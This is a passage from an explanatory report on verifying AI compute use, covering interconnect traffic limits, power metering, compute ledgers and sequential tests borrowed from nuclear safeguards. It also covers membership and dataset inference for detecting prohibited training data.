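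In the prototype, an ordinary network cable connected two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. A program on each server reported its traffic every 15 seconds, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin averaged the reports over five minutes.

| What the servers did | Traffic between them |
| --- | --- |
| Trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model or a small Mixtral model | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Trained the Llama model, exchanging updates only every 500 steps | None most of the time, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 gigabytes per second |
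| Answered questions with text | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generated images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generated short videos | Less than for images, with long gaps between bursts |

The training runs exceeded a limit of 1 megabyte per second, while the other workloads stayed below it, although image generation came fairly close. Loading a model onto the servers also exceeded the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or sending the model through a server where the verifier can check it first.

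The training run with rare updates used DiLoCo, a method designed to reduce communication. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the bursts. This result depends on the developer sending its updates at full speed. The prototype had one alert for traffic above 1 megabyte per second and another for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. A developer that slowed its exchanges to half a megabyte per second would stay below both thresholds and could still send the 100 gigabytes in about 56 hours.

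A frontier developer would find this much harder. At 1 megabyte per second, a single exchange of a terabyte of updates takes more than 11 days, so a 100-day run would have time for only eight. Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that a reasonable limit would slow training prohibitively, for example by a factor of 100, but they acknowledge that better distributed training methods could overcome the limits.

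Reinforcement learning is a more immediate problem. Most of its computation goes into generating the model's own attempts at a task, which is the same kind of computation as answering users. A developer might therefore do much of its reinforcement learning on chips that the ledger lists as unavailable for training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning methods that update only a small fraction of a model's weights.

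The monitoring program also ran on the machines it was monitoring, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the prototype trivially spoofable. They mention that Amodo built a similar limit at the same time, using separate network processors. Their own experiments used only four chips and small models. They conclude with fair confidence that interconnect limits are promising and simple to put in place, but that a version for use between rivals needs much better security. They are less confident in the details.

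### Independent measures of the total

The ledger is wrong if the developer has more chips than it admits, however carefully the verifier checks the declared workloads. Three thousand uncounted chips would provide as much hidden computing as the 3% remainder in the example. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and many small sites can work together as one data centre. Location checks built into future chips would help, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies.

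Electricity use provides a separate check. Suppose a chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.2 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle. A site with 100,000 chips that are idle 7% of the time should draw about 114.4 megawatts. If the chips are idle only 4% of the time, the site draws 116.8 megawatts, or 2.1% more. A meter can detect this difference, but the verifier has to know how much a busy chip should draw. If the verifier's estimate is 2% too low, an honest site will appear to be hiding nearly as much computing as the dishonest site in this example.

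Baker and colleagues propose combining power measurements with re-running. Trusted computers would first re-run a sample of declared workloads to confirm that they are genuine, then check whether the computing in all declared workloads adds up to the total estimated from power measurements. To hide a workload, the developer would have to fake both its job records and its power use. The method still needs trusted clusters for re-running, tamper-proof enclosures and better predictions of how much power a given workload should draw.

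Power consumption can help a verifier estimate how much computing took place, but it is much less useful for determining what the computing was for. Scher and Thiergart think a verifier would probably struggle to use power consumption to tell training from other work if a government was trying to disguise the training. They consider telling them apart more feasible if the developer grants temporary access to its code, because the verifier could then record how known workloads behave on the same machines.

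Network taps provide another check on the total. If they record data passing between chips while the ledger lists those chips as idle, the developer has to explain the discrepancy. Chip counts, power meters and taps have different sources of error. A developer that hides 3,000 chips in a known data centre would also have to hide their electricity use and traffic.

None of this works if the chips are in a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agrees, according to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, but treats unknown data centres as outside the scope of the design and thinks the solutions are more political than technical.

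### Verifying the share spent on capabilities research

To enforce a cap on the share of computing used for capabilities research, the verifier needs to know each job's purpose as well as its size. Dean and Larsen's proposal, published in November 2026, has four steps.

1. The company logs every workload with its chip type, chip-hours and time. For research jobs, it also records the owner, the code, the datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customers' queries, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the answers later feed into training.
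2. The company converts the time on different types of chip into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI classifiers and employees then divide the workloads into capabilities research and everything else, and the company estimates its idle time.
3. The company publishes the shares, for example every two weeks. It also has to explain its method, estimate its error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.
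4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Their sample disclosures show how the allocation might look before and after a company slows down.

| Use of computing time | Without pacing | With pacing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with answers later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
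| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A cap would limit the computing time in the first two rows, whose combined share falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen include some customer service in that share because a company can train new models on its current models' answers.

The conversion in the second step can change these shares considerably. Suppose a company does its capabilities research on 20,000 new chips and serves customers on 60,000 older ones. The research share is 40% if one new chip counts as two old ones, and 50% if it counts as three. Dean and Larsen would therefore require companies to publish their conversion ratios.

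Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 research projects that the company doesn't count as capabilities research. The company would pick them at random, in proportion to their computing time. If capabilities work takes up a tenth of the time labelled "other research", 30 picks have a 96% chance of including some of it. In the second disclosure above, that tenth would be about 1% of the company's computing. The sample is therefore large enough to detect capabilities work on this scale, provided that the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise it.

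However, the sample doesn't cover the 51% of computing listed as serving customers, where there is more room to hide research. Some customers pay for a service that doesn't retain their data, so the log would contain no transcripts for an auditor to check whether their queries were really the company's own research. Lifland also points out that a company could do its research with another company's public model. That computing wouldn't appear in its own ledger, so the auditor would have to look for payments to other AI companies or for research results with no matching workload.

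Dean and Larsen acknowledge that these four steps are not robust enough to verify a slowdown, during which companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They project that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure, but they don't present this figure as the result of a trial.

If the error is 6% of all the company's computing, a reported share of 20% could be as high as 26%, which would still be a large reduction from 66%. The same error matters more for the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen use to estimate the effect of their proposal, because a true share of 21% would give the company 40% more capabilities research than the cap allows. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. An error of 6% is far too large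 for finding individual training runs. At the example site, it would equal $7.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than seven times the EU threshold.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosures through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect executives to check their own companies more carefully if they could be punished for a false report. Those checks would help against employees who hide projects from management, but less against a chief executive who wants to deceive the auditor.

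### Where capabilities research ends

The proposal depends on a distinction that researchers disagree about. Dean and Larsen count any computing that improves capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. This includes experiments with algorithms and data, preparing training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models for these purposes. They admit that this category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases.

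Suppose a team trains a model to notice when it has misunderstood an instruction. The model becomes less likely to do something harmful by mistake, but also more useful for writing software. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, the whole project counts as capabilities research and uses up part of the company's cap. This strict definition makes safety research compete with capabilities research for the same computing time, but under a looser one, the company could relabel much of its ordinary research as safety work.

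Dean and Larsen think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't use the exempt computing to make large gains in capability. This seems right for deliberate, large-scale evasion. The definition matters more when a company is close to its cap, because reclassifying one large project could determine whether the company complies. An auditor could reduce such disputes by ruling on borderline projects before they start.

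Fist and colleagues would distinguish research by its risk. Once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. That could leave more ordinary product research unaffected, but an auditor would have to judge how dangerous each project is, which is harder than judging whether it might improve a model.

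Requiring a developer to spend a minimum share of its computing time on serving customers would avoid much of this dispute. Lifland and colleagues included such a rule in their August proposal, as one way to enforce a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The auditor would only have to distinguish genuine customers' queries from everything else, and could check those queries against payments and accounts. But a minimum close to 100% would leave almost no computing time for safety research.

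### How close these tools were to use in late 2026

Researchers still disagreed at the end of 2026 about how much new technology is needed to verify compliance. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that existing methods would be enough. Inspectors would have access to companies' digital information, work alongside employees and question them, and examine the hardware. The article argues that this would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run.

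This is plausible for a large run that many employees know about. It is less convincing for the last few percent of computing time in a ledger, because an inspector standing next to a server can't see what it is calculating. The inspectors would have to rely on company records and employees' answers, which are what the verifier is trying to check.

*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work. On this view, the ledger matters mainly for how much useful computing has to stop during a pause, and less for whether a pause is possible.

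Some of the necessary development had begun. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss re-running, physical sensors and secure hardware. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned test site where the company would build verification equipment and a government-funded institute would try to defeat it. The institute would design its attacks independently, including attempts to fake power readings, and Lucid Computing would not see the test plan in advance. The two would publish negative results as well.

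One of the project's targets is an error of at most 10%. If a 10% error applied to the total computing at the 100,000-chip site, it would amount to about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, enough to train the entire ten-job model.

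## Watching for small shortfalls that build up over time

Nuclear inspectors have spent decades looking for losses smaller than their measurement errors. A government that wants plutonium for a weapon could take a little each week from a civilian plant, so that no single week's accounts look wrong. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion. An AI developer could divert small amounts of the chip time tracked in a compute ledger in the same way.

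### Plutonium that goes missing slowly

At a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, the operator records what comes in and goes out, and periodically measures what is there. The IAEA calls the gap between the books and the measured stock material unaccounted for (MUF):

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{removals}) - \text{measured closing stock}.$$

If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 140 kg and ships 135 kg, its books show 505 kg. If the operator then measures only 503.5 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1.5 kg. Some gap is normal because every measurement has an error. Inspectors therefore typically treat the MUF as significant only if it exceeds two or three times its standard deviation.

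IAEA inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and the IAEA's goal is to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within a month. An advisory group proposed the numbers behind such goals in 1977. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group meant them as provisional guidelines rather than requirements.

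Large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, handle so much of it that even a 1% error is many times larger than 8 kg. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, illustrates this with a calculation that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant. The smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect is

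$$E = 3.29\,\delta A,$$

where $\delta$ is the relative measurement uncertainty and $A$ is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between two stocktakings. The factor 3.29 corresponds to a 95% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. With an uncertainty of 1% and one stocktaking a year, $E$ is 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still gives 1% as the expected uncertainty for plants of this type.

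More frequent accounting helps detect a sudden theft. About 144 kg of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in a week, so the formula gives a detectable loss of 4.7 kg. But a government that spread the theft of 8 kg over a year would take only 0.15 kg a week, about a tenth of the weekly standard error. Adding up the 52 weekly results would reduce the detectable annual loss to about 34 kg if their errors were independent, which is still more than four significant quantities. A full stocktaking takes about a week, so Lyman considers weekly ones utterly impractical. An operator that wants weekly figures has to estimate how much plutonium is still inside its equipment instead.

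Japan's older plant at Tokai shows how large the gaps can become. In January 2003, an official said that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than expected, according to Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003). A few months later, Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg, which was still more than seven significant quantities. It attributed the rest of the shortfall to liquid waste (106 kg), radioactive decay (29 kg) and the fuel's metal casings (12 kg). Lyman questions how Japan could reach such precise figures when plutonium in waste is so hard to measure.

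### The cumulative sum test

An inspector who tests each week separately throws away the evidence from earlier weeks. The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. The inspector keeps a running score,

$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - k\bigr),$$

and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold $h$. Here $x(t)$ is the amount by which week $t$'s shortfall exceeds its normal level, in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance $k$ every week keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. Because the score can't fall below zero, an honest party can't build up credit and use it to cheat later.

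With $k = 0.3$, five weeks might look like this.

| Week | Excess shortfall $x(t)$ | $x(t) - k$ | Score $S(t)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The usual choice for $k$ is half the shortfall that the inspector most wants to detect, so $k = 0.3$ suits a weekly loss of 0.6 standard deviations. The statistician David Siegmund derived an approximation for the average number of weeks before an alarm:

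$$\text{average weeks} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \mu - k, \quad b = h + 1.166,$$

where $\mu$ is the true weekly loss in standard deviations. It assumes independent, normally distributed errors. With $h = 8$ and no loss, $\Delta$ is −0.3 and the formula gives a false alarm about every 1,320 weeks, or 25 years. With a loss of 0.6, $\Delta$ is 0.3 and the average time to detection is about 25 weeks.

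A simpler rule is to raise an alarm whenever a single week's shortfall exceeds three standard deviations. That rule takes about 122 weeks to detect the same loss and gives a false alarm every 741 weeks. The cumulative sum test detects this loss sooner and gives fewer false alarms.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and slows detection only a little. With $h = 10$ instead of 8, false alarms would occur every 4,470 weeks, while detection would take 32 weeks instead of 25. This matters for an inspector who watches 20 plants, because with $h = 8$ the inspector would get a false alarm about every 66 weeks.

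*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) applies the test to duration and power data. The method keeps a separate score for each and raises an alarm as soon as either score reaches the threshold, so a diverter has to keep both kinds of data looking normal.

No test can make up for data that arrive late or that nobody examines. In 2005, the operator of Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant discovered that a pipe had been leaking for about nine months. The escaped liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium, an average of about 5 kg a week. At a plant with Rokkasho's throughput and a 1% error, a weekly loss of that size would be more than three standard deviations, and a cumulative sum test would detect it within about a month. According to Lyman, the operator had claimed in 2001 that its near-real-time accounting was fully operational, but its safeguards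 department noticed the first anomaly only after about eight months.

### Why repeated checks spoil a p-value

An inspector might add up all the data every week and recalculate an ordinary p-value instead of keeping a score. Each recalculation adds another chance of getting a low p-value by luck. Suppose the inspector flags a discrepancy in either direction the first time the p-value falls below 0.05. A compliant party then has a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first week, about 14% within five weeks and about 32% within a year. If the inspector never stops checking, a false alarm is eventually certain.

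Scientists make the same mistake when they look at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to doing this. The paper also quotes a researcher who tested about 25 people, then 10 more, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way, and who later disavowed her conclusion.

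The Bonferroni correction requires knowing how many checks there will be, which the inspector can't know because a treaty has no fixed end date and an inspector who sees something odd will want to look again. A sequential test keeps its error guarantee even when the inspector checks the data repeatedly.

### Evidence as winnings in a fair game

One such test works like gambling. The inspector starts with one unit of imaginary money and each week bets 40% of what they have that the shortfall will be above its normal median. A week above the median multiplies the money by 1.4, and a week below multiplies it by 0.6. If the party is honest, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the inspector can't expect to gain anything.

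If 12 of the first 14 weeks are above the median, the inspector has $1.4^{12} \times 0.6^{2} = 20.4$ units. Either the party is dishonest or the inspector has been very lucky. The probability of ever turning one unit into 20 or more in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, an inspector who always stopped on reaching 20 would make a profit on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. An inspector who raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks the total.

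Ramdas and colleagues call the final amount an e-value, a number that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the party complied. The week-by-week record of the money is a test martingale. It starts at 1 and never goes below zero, and if the party complies, its expected value next week equals its value this week. The inspector can stop, continue or change the bet at any time without losing the guarantee, as long as each bet is fair and the inspector places it before seeing the result.

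The inspector could also combine evidence from two sources by betting half the money on power readings and half on network records. The average of two e-values is still an e-value even if the sources are correlated, whereas Fisher's method would need a correction.

The guarantee makes the test less sensitive. In an ordinary test with a single planned check, 12 or more of 14 weeks above the median would have a p-value of about 0.006, far stronger evidence than the 5% that the betting test provides. The coin bet also ignores how far each week is from the median. With a loss of 0.6 standard deviations, it takes about 30 weeks on average to reach 20 units. The best bet uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the week's result is if the party is cheating than if it is honest. For normally distributed errors, this bet multiplies the money by $e^{0.6x - 0.18}$ each week and reaches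 20 units in about 19 weeks.

But these figures are for cheating that starts in the first week. If the party is honest for two years and then cheats, the inspector will have lost nearly all the money by then, and will need about 123 more weeks to win it back and reach 20. The inspector can reduce this delay by setting aside part of the original unit for new bets that start in later weeks. With a share of $1/(j(j+1))$ for the bet that starts in week $j$, detection after two honest years takes about 70 weeks, and the lifetime false-alarm rate is still at most 5%. *E-detectors* (2022) notes that the delay in such schemes typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

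An inspector who can accept an occasional false alarm does better by starting a new bet with a full unit every week. The e-detectors in that paper do this, then either add up the winnings of all the bets or take the largest. Taking the largest gives Page's test on a different scale. With the likelihood-ratio bet, a score of 8 on Page's test means the best-timed bet has grown about 122-fold.

The theory of e-detectors guarantees that false alarms at this threshold come at least 122 weeks apart on average. Siegmund's figure of 1,320 weeks is much longer because his calculation makes full use of the assumption about the errors. To guarantee 1,320 weeks by the betting argument, the inspector would have to raise $h$ to about 12, which would increase the detection time from 25 weeks to 38.

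### Testing a compute ledger every week

A verifier can apply these tests to the unexplained remainder in a compute ledger. Suppose that at the site with 100,000 chips, the remainder is normally 3% of all chip time, with a weekly standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. One standard deviation is then equivalent to 500 chips running all week. The table shows how long each test would take to detect an increase in the remainder, and how much hidden computing the developer would have done by then, assuming 40% utilisation.

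| Chips doing hidden work | Weekly increase in standard deviations | Cumulative sum test | Three-sigma rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.1 | 430 weeks, $5.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 536 weeks, $6.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| 150 | 0.3 | 84 weeks, $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 288 weeks, $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| 300 | 0.6 | 25 weeks, $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 122 weeks, $8.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
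| 500 | 1 | 12 weeks, $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 44 weeks, $5.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| 1,500 | 3 | 3 weeks, $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 2 weeks, $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |

On average, the cumulative sum test would detect each of these increases before the hidden computing reached the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The three-sigma rule is faster only for the largest increase. The verifier could reasonably run both, which would produce a false alarm about once every nine years.

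These results look much better than the ledger's precision would suggest, because the test looks for changes from the normal level. If the logging software always misses 1% of chip time, that error is already part of the normal level. For the same reason, the test can't detect a developer that was hiding work before monitoring began and never increased the amount. The verifier needs other evidence, such as re-runs of declared workloads, that the developer wasn't already hiding work when monitoring began.

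The verifier also needs an accurate estimate of the normal level. An estimate from one trusted year has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. If the estimate is too low by that amount, false alarms will come about every 290 weeks instead of every 1,320. If new software or older chips raise an honest developer's remainder by 0.15 points, the average time to a false alarm falls to 84 weeks.

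A betting test would have the same problem, because its bets are fair only if the verifier knows what honest weeks look like. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that earlier change-detection methods typically rely on a training period or some assumption about the data before and after the change.

*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) found a related problem when using a cumulative sum test to recognise ships by their radio transmitters. It measured how far the false-alarm guarantee failed in tests run days after the baseline was recorded. A ledger verifier should expect similar trouble from maintenance problems that last several weeks, since both Siegmund's formula and the simple coin bet assume that a bad week doesn't make the next one more likely to be bad.

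A developer that writes its own ledger entries can also game the test. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) lists three ways to do this: exploiting the schedule of checks, manipulating the evidence, and using any discretion in how metrics are defined. The paper notes that most research on strategic behaviour in audits covers only a single interaction, whereas continuous monitoring gives the audited party time to adapt.

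For example, the developer might notice that a week's remainder is going to be low and fill the gap with hidden work. If it kept the remainder exactly 0.3 standard deviations above normal every week, the score would stay at zero, and the developer would gain about $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP a year. The verifier could still catch it, because such a constant remainder would be suspicious and the running total would be three standard deviations too high after 100 weeks. The IAEA likewise looks at the total MUF over several periods as well as the MUF for each period.

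The developer could instead keep the remainder normal by inflating other entries. Nuclear inspectors watch for what the IAEA calls MUF tuners, entries such as waste or discarded material that an operator can adjust to make the MUF come out right. A developer could adjust the recomputation entry in its ledger the same way. Scher and Thiergart note that a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP may take $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ because chips repeat some calculations to save memory. A developer that falsely claimed this much recomputation could hide $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP without changing the remainder. The verifier should therefore apply the same tests to claimed recomputation, crashed jobs and idle time.

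### Where the nuclear parallel fails

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA's system a vital role model for overseeing AI computing. It argues that the combination of accounts, inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images makes cheating detectable in practice, citing the discovery of Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities. That is a good argument for combining several kinds of evidence, but weaker support for the idea that accounts can reveal a slow loss at a known site. Nuclear inspectors have found such losses difficult to detect even with a substance they can weigh.

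When nuclear accounts don't balance, the operator can look for the missing material. At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, the material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg by 1994, much of it probably powder stuck inside the equipment. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in 1996 that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg. A verifier of computing can't search for missing chip time in this way. If it doubts last March's ledger, it can re-run the work that the developer declared, but it can't recount the hours to see what else the chips did.

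Some measurement errors in nuclear accounts also cancel in the running total. The closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so if an operator measures that stock 1 kg too low, the MUF is 1 kg too high in the first period and 1 kg too low in the second. A ledger has no closing stock, so if the logging software misses an hour in one week, the next week's records don't offset the error.

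The chips themselves are a closer match for nuclear material, but only for material that comes in whole items such as fuel rods. The IAEA expects a MUF of exactly zero at sites that only store or use such items, and a verifier can expect the same when counting chips. But chips are harder to trace once they leave a site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that border detectors can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, whereas chips emit nothing comparable.

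Computing records are also easier to falsify than records of nuclear material. If a plant operator removes plutonium but leaves it in the books, an inspector can open the container and measure what is there. If a developer rewrites an old log, the inspector has no such physical check. A verifier that collects hashes as the work happens can detect the rewrite, but not a record that was false from the start. The sequential tests should use the figures the developer originally committed to, with any later corrections listed separately. Otherwise the developer could lower its score by revising earlier weeks.

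Lyman's account of Rokkasho suggests that safeguards also depend on cooperation. The team that designed the plant's safeguards named open and full cooperation between the IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator as the most important factor in the system's success. Lyman concludes that even the most advanced system would probably fail if the parties were hostile to each other. Rival governments trying to limit each other's AI training would be in this position.

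Finally, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and weapon design, and the IAEA has used the same figure of 8 kg since the 1970s. But the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as software improves. Seferis and Fist cite a fall of about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today would take $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ after one year and $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ after two. In the example with 300 hidden chips, the cumulative sum test raises an alarm after about $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on average. This would be early enough to stop such a model in the first year, but too late two years from now unless the verifier had made the ledger more precise by then.

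## Testing a finished model for prohibited training data

A verifier can learn from chip counts and electricity meters how much computing a developer did, but almost nothing about its training data. If the verifier suspects the developer used a prohibited dataset, it may have only the finished model, or an interface for querying the model, and then has to look for traces of the data in the model's predictions.

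Training leaves such traces because it reduces the model's loss, or prediction error, on the texts in the training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in that data. In the simplest version, the verifier measures the model's loss on the text and flags it if the loss is below a cutoff. But a standard safety warning will have a low loss in any good model, whether or not the model trained on it. More refined versions compare the loss with that of a second model, with the loss on slightly altered copies of the text, or with how far ordinary compression software can shrink the text. Another version uses only the loss on the words that the model predicted least well.

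### Why a single text reveals so little

Researchers usually rate these tests by their AUC, the probability that a random training text gets a more incriminating score than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Large language models train on trillions of tokens and typically use each text only once, so the effect of training on one text is small compared with the natural differences in how predictable texts are.

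Some early results looked much better than guessing because of a flaw in the comparison. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2023 as training texts and later articles as the comparison. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Dataset Inference* that a leading test had an AUC of about 0.7 on this benchmark, but only about 0.5 when both groups of articles came from the same period. When they replaced the older articles with others from before 2023 that the model had never trained on, the AUC was still 0.7, so the test had been detecting the age of the articles.

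*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids this flaw by testing models partway through their training. The texts come in random order, so those the model has already trained on differ only by chance from those still to come. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the tests did significantly better than random guessing (an AUC of 0.5). Frontier models are far larger and tend to memorize more, so the tests might work better on them, but a verifier shouldn't rely on that.

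A stronger method is to train many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and check which group the suspect model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested this on models with up to a billion parameters. The method beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. To apply it to a frontier model, a verifier would need several times as much computing as the developer used to train it.

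The AUC also may not show how well a test performs at strict cutoffs. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that researchers should measure how many training texts a test finds when its false-alarm rate is 0.1% or less. This is the right standard for a verifier, which may have to check many innocent texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one test in *CheckMIABench* found about two and a half times as many training texts as guessing would, but only on the smallest model.

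Near-duplicates cause further false alarms. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag texts or images that only resemble something in the training data. A model that trained on one edition of an equipment manual might therefore fail a test for another edition. The paper also describes how an accused developer could discredit an auditor by showing these errors to a judge.

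### Pooling weak evidence from a whole dataset

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a dataset by pooling weak evidence from many of its items. A score that is barely better than guessing on one text can still be useful this way. For example, if the score has an AUC of 0.55, comparing 1,000 suspect texts with 1,000 others gives a z-score of about 4.

Suppose part of a laboratory's archive of restricted protocols has leaked, and a regulator suspects a developer of training on the leaked documents. The method of Maini and colleagues would work as follows.

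1. The regulator assembles a suspect set of leaked protocols and a held-out set of comparable protocols that never left the archive. It splits each set at random into two parts, A and B.
2. It runs the A parts through the model and computes 52 different membership scores for each text.
3. It fits a linear regression that predicts from these scores which set a text came from. The regression gives the most weight to the scores that best separate the two sets.
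4. It uses the same weights to calculate one combined score for each text in the B parts.
5. It applies a t-test to check whether the suspect texts in B look more like training data, on average, than the held-out texts in B.

The regulator learns the weights on A and tests them on B, so a chance pattern in A can't produce a false alarm in B. The regulator needs the third step because no single score works for every kind of text. A score based on replacing words with synonyms, for example, worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts.

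Maini and colleagues tried the method on 20 parts of the Pile, a public collection of texts, using models whose training data they knew. With 1,000 texts from each part and a p-value cutoff of 0.1, they detected all 20 on a 12-billion-parameter model. Many of the p-values were around $10^{-30}$ or lower. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. Detection was harder with smaller models and with models whose developers had removed duplicate texts from the training data.

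The test for false alarms compared pairs of sets, each containing 500 texts that the model had never trained on. All 20 p-values were above 0.1, so there were no false alarms at that cutoff. This is encouraging, but it is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. A regulator would want many more trials and a much stricter cutoff before accusing anyone.

The method needs the model's loss on each text, which many public interfaces don't provide. Maini and colleagues expect a court or other trusted third party to obtain it. The held-out set is a bigger obstacle, because it has to be secret and statistically indistinguishable from the suspect set. If the leak contained mostly older protocols, the regulator could repeat the mistake of the Wikipedia benchmark. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that the source of the data may no longer be available, which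 would prevent anyone from collecting comparable texts afterwards. The archive could prepare by choosing a tenth of its documents at random and never sharing them.

Even then, a developer would be harder to catch if it used only some of the suspect documents. If it trained on a fifth of them, the average signal would be a fifth as strong, and the regulator would need about 25 times as many texts. A positive result also wouldn't show how much of the training data came from the archive. A regulator could therefore use dataset inference to help enforce a ban on a specific dataset, but not to determine whether a model was trained "primarily" on biological sequences.

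### The order in which a dataset appears

A verifier can test a model without held-out texts if someone shuffled the dataset before publishing it. Suppose a public file contains 1,000 exam questions in shuffled order. A model that trained on the file may have memorized part of the sequence, and will then assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in other orders. If the model never trained on the file, it is no more likely to assign the highest probability to the published order than to any other.

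Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. The verifier measures the probability that the model assigns to the published order, then does the same for $m$ random shuffles. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a higher probability than the published order}}{m+1}.$$

The published order and 99 shuffles make 100 orders. If the model never trained on the file, each is equally likely to come first, so the published order comes first only 1% of the time. This holds for any model, and the verifier doesn't need to know what else the model trained on.

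The p-value can't be lower than $1/(m+1)$, so very strong evidence would require a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version. They cut the file into about 50 blocks, compare the published order of each block with the average of its shuffles, and apply a t-test to the differences. These p-values are approximate, but they can be very small.

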